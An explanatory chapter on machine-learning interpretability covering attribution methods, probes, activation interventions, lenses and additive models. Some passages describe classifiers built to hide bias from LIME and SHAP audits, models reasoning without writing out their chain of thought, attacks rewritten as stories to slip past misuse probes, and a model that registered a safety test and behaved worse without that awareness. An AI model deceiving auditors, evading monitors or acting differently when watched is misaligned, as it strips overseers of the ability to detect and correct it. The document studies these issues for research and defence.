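A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, so using it to score the feature's importance can miss the effect of a larger change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is the function's only input.

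Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

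Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives 1/2 to each, as with the spam filter. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

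*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution should have, because every experimental check it considered mixed up faults in the altered data, the model and the attribution method. For example, if greying out part of a photograph lowers a score, the part may be important, or the network may never have seen a photograph like that. Later researchers tried a different check, replacing the trained weights with random ones. The original argument that integrated gradients was the unique choice needed repair. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others had found counterexamples, and supplies new sets of properties that single out the method within a class of methods. Such proofs are useful to someone who already knows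 which properties a task requires.

Integrated gradients is only partly an outside test, because software normally uses the network's weights to compute the gradients. Without the weights, a bank's customer or an outside auditor could slightly change a number such as income, but not a word, because words aren't on a numerical scale. For text, researchers instead take gradients with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words within a language model, so they are working inside the model.

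### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For a rejected loan applicant, the change might be an income £4,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) connects the idea with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and discusses using these explanations to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. A program can look for such a change by trying nearby inputs until the decision flips. There are usually several, and a lender that reports only the higher income might leave the applicant unaware that a smaller loan would also have been approved. The explanation describes only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the extra £4,000 would make the applicant more likely to repay.

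### Classifiers built to look harmless

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier but has to let regulators query it. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of real records, and those copies tend to look artificial. A classifier that can tell them apart from real records can therefore discriminate in real cases and appear unbiased when tested. Slack and colleagues built such classifiers for three datasets. Each was meant to decide by race or gender alone on real records and by a harmless feature on artificial ones. The last two columns give the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked something other than race or gender as the most important feature.

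| Dataset | Records | Deciding feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. When the classifiers used two harmless features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67 per cent on COMPAS and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up, which tends to spread credit over several features. The classifiers designed to fool SHAP also matched the openly biased original less often, on 91 per cent of held-out cases for COMPAS, 80 per cent for German Credit and 75 per cent for Communities and Crime, while those designed to fool LIME always matched it.

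The experiment weakens the case for using LIME or SHAP to audit an uncooperative company. It is less worrying for developers who examine their own models, since LIME correctly picked out race in the openly biased classifier. A simpler outside test, a table of actual decisions for each group, would have exposed the disguised classifiers because they decided almost entirely by race or gender on real records. Researchers are still working on more robust explanations, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt.

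The scores can be misleading in a similar way even when nobody designed the model to deceive. Nothing in training makes a network behave sensibly on records with impossible combinations of values, yet its behaviour on those records affects the scores.

### How often the methods disagree

Many users run several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

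Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they took each method's 11 highest-ranked words and counted how many held the same position in another method's list. For most pairs of methods, the share was under 10 per cent. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image parts being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

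In a follow-up survey, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Methods can disagree without either having failed. On the table-based datasets, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed, as we should expect if one pair measures the effect of a small change and the other divides up a total. A user who knows which of these quantities matters can disregard the other pair, but the coloured bar charts shown to survey participants don't provide enough information to do this on their own.

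*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model, and takes no position on how much they are worth.

### The impossibility theorem

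Even when the methods disagree, one of them could still be reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a large family of these methods cannot reliably show how a model's output would respond if one feature moved within a limited range around its present value. This is a common kind of question. A loan applicant, for instance, might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

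The theorem has four conditions.

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both this condition and completeness.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. A black image or a typical training set will usually do.
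- The possible models are varied enough. They must include models that behave in any way the user wants to tell apart within the range, and that follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose a user relies on the scores to decide whether a model is type A, in which raising the feature helps, or type B, in which it hurts. Under the four conditions, the user's lowest success rate on any type A model and lowest success rate on any type B model add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1 (½ + ½), so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin toss.

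A complete method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the input. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A's output climbs steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps climbing. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it climbs to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the input, and keeps falling. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because the output has risen by 1 overall. Yet increasing the feature further raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score, because its behaviour elsewhere can make up the difference.

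The same problem arises with the counting network from earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With both inputs on, the output is 0, the same as at a baseline with both off. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each input a score of 0, even though switching off either input changes the output to 1. The plain gradient of −1 correctly shows that reducing either input raises the output, and a counterfactual explanation also gives the correct direction.

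People draw this faulty conclusion in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge the eligibility rules for cancer trials. Its researchers took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further assumptions.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they compared the scores with what happened when they changed a feature. They tested how well the scores predicted whether increasing the feature would raise the output and, separately, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost throughout. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better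 on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

### Correlated features

Other negative results concern features that carry overlapping information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for whole groups can succeed.

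*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked proof. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as income and house price. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. An analyst can instead report the pair as tied.

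*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. For example, suppose a thermometer's reading is the true temperature plus electrical noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large score even though its reading alone carries no information about temperature.

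This objection depends on what the user is studying. The score correctly describes the model, which does use the second sensor. But it misleads a scientist who treats the model as a microscope on the world and concludes that the sensor's readings rise and fall with the temperature.

### The case for narrower questions

The best defence of these methods is that each suits a narrower question than "why did the model do that?" Bilodeau and colleagues themselves supply part of this defence by proving that the plain gradient is completely reliable for telling whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, even though it fails to share out credit correctly on 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

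For larger changes, they recommend stating the task exactly and then querying the model many times. In one example, a diagnostic model should ignore a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 queries would detect improper sensitivity to the watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This method still tests the model from outside, and it is simpler than SHAP. Its drawback is the number of queries needed, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

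Completeness is useful for explaining how one output differs from another. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit records, where a customer may want an itemised account of how their premium differs from a standard one. Shapley values and integrated gradients provide that account, but it is a mistake to treat it as advice on what to change.

LIME's newsgroup result suggests another modest use for explanations, as a source of leads. Checking a suspicious word in an explanation takes only a few minutes, so a false lead does little harm. This reasoning fails when a hospital or a court treats the explanation as conclusive, and much of the demand for explanations comes from such places.

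### Language models and their written reasoning

Attribution methods were easiest to apply to models that produce one number, such as a risk score for a loan. A chatbot produces a long reply, and an agent produces a series of actions. Researchers can still change one detail of a prompt and compare the results. Unlike a loan model, many language models also provide evidence in the form of a chain of thought, which is reasoning they write in ordinary language before they answer or act.

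A model's chain of thought is outside evidence because it is output that can be read without access to activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading it gives overseers an unusual chance to notice an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They recommended using this monitoring alongside other safety methods and warned that it misses some misbehaviour. They also thought the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

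However, the text a model writes is not a record of its computation. A model can write down reasons that played little part in its answer, or reach the answer without writing the decisive step. The counting network and the difference network computed the same outputs for all four on-off inputs in different ways, and different computations could likewise produce the same written explanation.

By late 2026, the evidence from written reasoning was getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In practice, the monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. In AISI's technical report of 2 December, *Evidence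 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

Anthropic reported the same concern a day later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning may still be honest in the reasoning it does write, but a reader can no longer assume that a difficult plan must show up in the text. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic is putting more emphasis on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

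## Reading activations without changing them

Monitors that inspect activations rely on passive reading, in which a researcher records the activations while the model runs as usual and computes something from the record. This does not affect the model's output. In an intervention, by contrast, the researcher changes the activations partway through a run and looks for a change in the output.

### A linear probe, trained by hand

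The standard tool for passive reading is the linear probe. For an activation h, it gives the probability

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each neuron, b is a bias, and σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to ½. The weights define a direction. If all but one of them are 0, the probe uses a single neuron as a detector.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and four labelled passages produce the activations below.

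| Activation (A, B) | Violent passage? | Probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 0.82 |
| (3, 1) | yes | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | no | 0.18 |
| (1, 3) | no | 0.05 |

Training starts with all weights at 0, so every passage gets a probability of ½. The error for each passage is its label (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus this probability, which is +½ for the violent passages and −½ for the others. One training step multiplies each activation by its error and adds the results to w:

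½(2, 1) + ½(3, 1) − ½(1, 2) − ½(1, 3) = (1.5, −1.5)

The errors add up to 0, so b stays at 0. The score is now 1.5 × (A − B), which is positive for both violent passages and negative for the other two. Further steps would push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

High accuracy on new passages would show only that a weighted sum can decode the property from this layer, not that the model uses it. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because a layer can hold information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. For instance, the counting network's two inputs determine whether exactly one of them is on, but no linear probe on them gets all four cases right.

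### Control tasks

Even the claim that a property can be decoded needs a check, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task that has no linguistic content. Their main example was labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

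selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested the measure on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one, so its accuracy reveals much less about ELMo. The four activations above illustrate why. If we label (2, 1) and (1, 3) "yes" and the other two "no", no straight line separates the groups, so a linear probe gets at most three right, while a probe with a hidden layer can memorise all four.

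Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from easier access to each word's identity.

Their explanation also points to a weakness in the measure. Random labels depend only on the word, so a layer that clearly records word identity makes the control task easy for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that reads a model through a prompt. The probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which would have made it the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of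 reading the information from the model.

### Three ways to intervene

To find out whether the model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers test for a causal effect by changing the activations. They have three main methods.

**Ablation** sets a neuron, or an activation's component along a chosen direction, to zero. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, makes this change, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of a normal run. If h is the original activation and u is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is h − (h · u)u.

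**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input and replaces the activation at the same layer with the saved one, either entirely or along one direction. If the output moves towards the first input's output, the copied part carries information that affects the answer.

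**Steering** adds a direction to an activation during a run. The researcher chooses the direction, often a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, multiplies it by a strength before adding it, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected.

Suppose the layer with the four passages belongs to a model that estimates reading difficulty, and the rest of this model just adds A and B. The table shows each method applied to the non-violent passage (1, 2), always along the probe's direction, A − B.

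| Intervention | New activation | Probe's probability of violence | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 0.18 | 3 |
| Ablate the direction | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 3 |
| Patch the direction from (3, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 3 |
| Steer by adding 2 × (1, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.99 | 3 |

The probe's output changes every time, while the model's output stays the same. Ablation also leaves the outputs for the other three passages unchanged, even though it makes the activations for (2, 1) and (1, 2) identical, so no probe could tell those passages apart. The layer does affect the output. Patching in the whole activation (3, 1) changes the output from 3 to 4 because it also alters the sum A + B. The probe was accurate about the layer, but violence has no effect on this model's estimate.

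Patching can also supply the labels for a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. In the layers it focused on, all 50 probes beat their controls.

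### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a real case like the toy example. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and asked which grammatical properties it uses to do so. A property may lie along many directions, so they removed it repeatedly:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
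2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.

Any large change to the activations might harm the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows four of their six properties, measured at the last layer with the words of the sentence visible to the model.

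| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label guess | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

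A probe could identify the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet erasing that information from the activations slightly improved word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy by over 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

The random control matters most for a property missing from the table, the grammatical link between each word and the word it depends on. Removing this property meant removing 738 directions, which cut word prediction to 7 per cent. Removing 738 random directions cut it to 12 per cent, so most of the damage would have happened whatever the directions encoded.

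When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did slightly more harm than removing random directions. The effects were larger when they removed the information from middle layers, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries there and no longer need them at the end. The results therefore don't show that BERT ignores phrases in general. A finding that a model doesn't use a property applies only to the layer and task tested. The method also erases only what a linear classifier can find, and it can remove properties that are correlated with the target.

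### Lenses that turn activations into words

Researchers can use a lens without first choosing what to look for, whereas a probe tests for one thing and requires labelled examples. The blogger mischief's guide *the logit lens zoo* (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output a person can more or less interpret, usually a ranked list of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes and generates.

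At each token, a typical language model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", which applies W_U to the residual stream at middle layers, as if the model had stopped there. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this in effect assumes the skipped layers change nothing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the information is not yet in the output's coordinates.

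Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words. Its final table scores "cat" by the first number in the stream and "dog" by the second, and its later layers swap the two numbers. A middle activation of (3, 1) then becomes (1, 3), and the model outputs "dog", but applying the logit lens to (3, 1) gives "cat". We can find the swap by changing one middle number at a time. Raising the first by 0.1 raises the second final number by 0.1, and raising the second raises the first final number by 0.1. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects per unit of change, here with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (1, 3), which correctly decodes to "dog".

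In a real model the effects of a nudge vary from prompt to prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, dealt with this by averaging. Their Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, has one table for each layer l:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J(l) · h ) )

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Norm rescales the numbers as the model does, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. Computing J(l) takes many backward passes through the model, but reading a layer afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

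Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For one prompt, the intermediate step was Mars and the answer was "red". On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave meaningless fragments lower down. The tuned lens, which fits each layer's map to predict the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens ranked the known steps higher than the other methods did on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

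These tests show that the lens finds the right words, but not that the model computes with the corresponding directions. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues had to change the activations. On the multi-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions. Swapping one intermediate for another also changed the answer to match more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with the others.

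Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the tuned lens's failure in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). Fitting a map to the final output rewards guessing what later layers will work out. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later processing, so it stays closer to what the layer represents at that point.

Nanda's group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on two versions of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of one version and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. Model size may explain the conflicting results. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and did not know whether small ones contain the same structure.

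Even in large models, roughly the first third of the layers gave mostly noise. *R-lens* (2026) reduced this noise by treating some of the model's non-linear steps as constants during the backward pass, so that errors build up less. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2. The Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14, so some of the early noise came from that lens itself.

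Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) included this change in the J++ lens, which they announced in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the results with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They also filter out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens found known intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they present this as an early result. The tests matter because filtering makes a list of words look cleaner whether or not the underlying map has improved.

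### Probes that watch deployed models

Companies now use probes to detect misuse. A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed, while a second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has put into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on short prompts and then tested them under different conditions. The figures below are error rates.

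| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

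The averaging probe failed because the long prompts had over 900,000 tokens on average, so a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01 per cent of what the probe averaged. A 2025 design that takes the highest running average fixed this but raised many false alarms, including on 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. The attention probe, which weights the tokens within short windows, was the best compromise among the three probes in the table. Its overall error was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it still missed many attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

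Even a small false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. The attention probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks, and the probe would flag about 91 of them and about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

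Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe is more elaborate. It is a small network that updates its score with every token, so it can flag the harmful part of a long session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe then detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text. The probe flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless test sessions, and 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

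The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since Alfano and colleagues trained it on over a million labelled passages from the same sources as the test. On single requests from a separate benchmark, the probe caught 78.7 per cent of harmful requests and flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless ones, but the language models did better when few false alarms were acceptable. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had beaten the model's own safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 per cent to 0.56 per cent. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

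### When a correlate is enough

A monitor may need only a signal that reliably correlates with what it is meant to detect. A probe for phrase boundaries in BERT would work well even though the last layer doesn't use them. A hospital or a software company cares whether an alarm is right, not whether the model relies on the signal behind it. Such a tool should be judged by its error rates on realistic data, which the Gemini and Iris studies report. By this standard, an ablation experiment would add little.

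A correlate that is reliable in one setting can disappear in another. The averaging probe missed one in seven short attacks but nearly every long one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector that scores 0.998 out of a perfect 1 may not be identifying malicious content. Causal evidence could help, because further training could erase a direction the model doesn't use without hurting performance, whereas a direction it needs for the harmful behaviour should be harder to lose. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would still work on a model that tries to evade it, especially if developers also used the probe's scores in training.

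Lenses have a related limit as monitors. Gurnee and colleagues think their lens could help flag transcripts for review, but they don't claim it is sufficient. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the representations the lens reads, and a plan might depend on a concept that has no single-token name. A commenter on Nanda's review tested a published lens as a detector of one hidden behaviour. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counts words scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin set in advance.

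Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which factors drove a model's decision. Reading activations without changing them cannot establish this. During one safety test, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had registered the situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues had to ablate the directions for those words to find that the model sometimes behaved worse without them. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for forming such hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

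Interventions can mislead too, although the philosopher Ian Hacking defended them as grounds for believing in things we can't see directly. Nanda notes that ablating "fake" may simply stop the model from writing the word, and that what a model has written affects what it does next. An ablation or a strong push can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, much as LIME's altered records may not resemble any real applicant. Even an accurate reading doesn't guarantee a successful intervention. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a case in which a detector scored 0.94 at predicting an agent's failures, yet acting on its warnings made the agent succeed less often.

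## Alternative models built to be understood

Designers make an alternative model interpretable by restricting its form before training. The main dispute is over how much this reduces accuracy, and the reduction differs between a hospital's table of test results and a page of text.

### Reading and editing an additive model

The generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve, reads a score off every curve, and adds up the scores. With extra terms for pairs of features, it becomes

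g(E[y]) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, E[y] is the probability of death. β is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of features i and j beyond their separate curves. The function g turns a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

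*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used this kind of model to predict deaths from pneumonia. A doctor reads the model as a set of graphs. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches about 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. Each pair of features has a heat map, and the one for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest adults with cancer.

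The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. For an 86-year-old whose other scores are all zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, a 14 per cent risk. If a fever adds 1 point, the total rises to −0.85 and the risk to 30 per cent.

A doctor can edit the model just as directly, by deleting a term or by redrawing part of one curve without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues centre every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower predicted risk overall.

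### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

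A less accurate method that learned if-then rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed would have sent asthmatics home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

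The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns might be hidden in them. If pregnant women also received intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead, in which correcting the asthma error meant changing one weight.

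Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. It described 14,199 patients by 46 features, and 1,542 of the patients had died. The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (black box) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
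| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive models. All the gaps are small, so the safest conclusion is that making the models readable did not measurably reduce performance here.

The asthma pattern appeared again, as one of 56 terms that a doctor could inspect, delete or redraw. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before editing the model. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently recorded every normal rate as zero.

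Finding the errors in a readable model still takes outside knowledge. Someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The data could not show the correct curve, because few of the asthmatics had gone without intensive care, so a doctor who redraws the curve is replacing a measurement with a judgement. Removing the asthma feature and retraining might not help either, since related features such as wheezing could pick up the same pattern.

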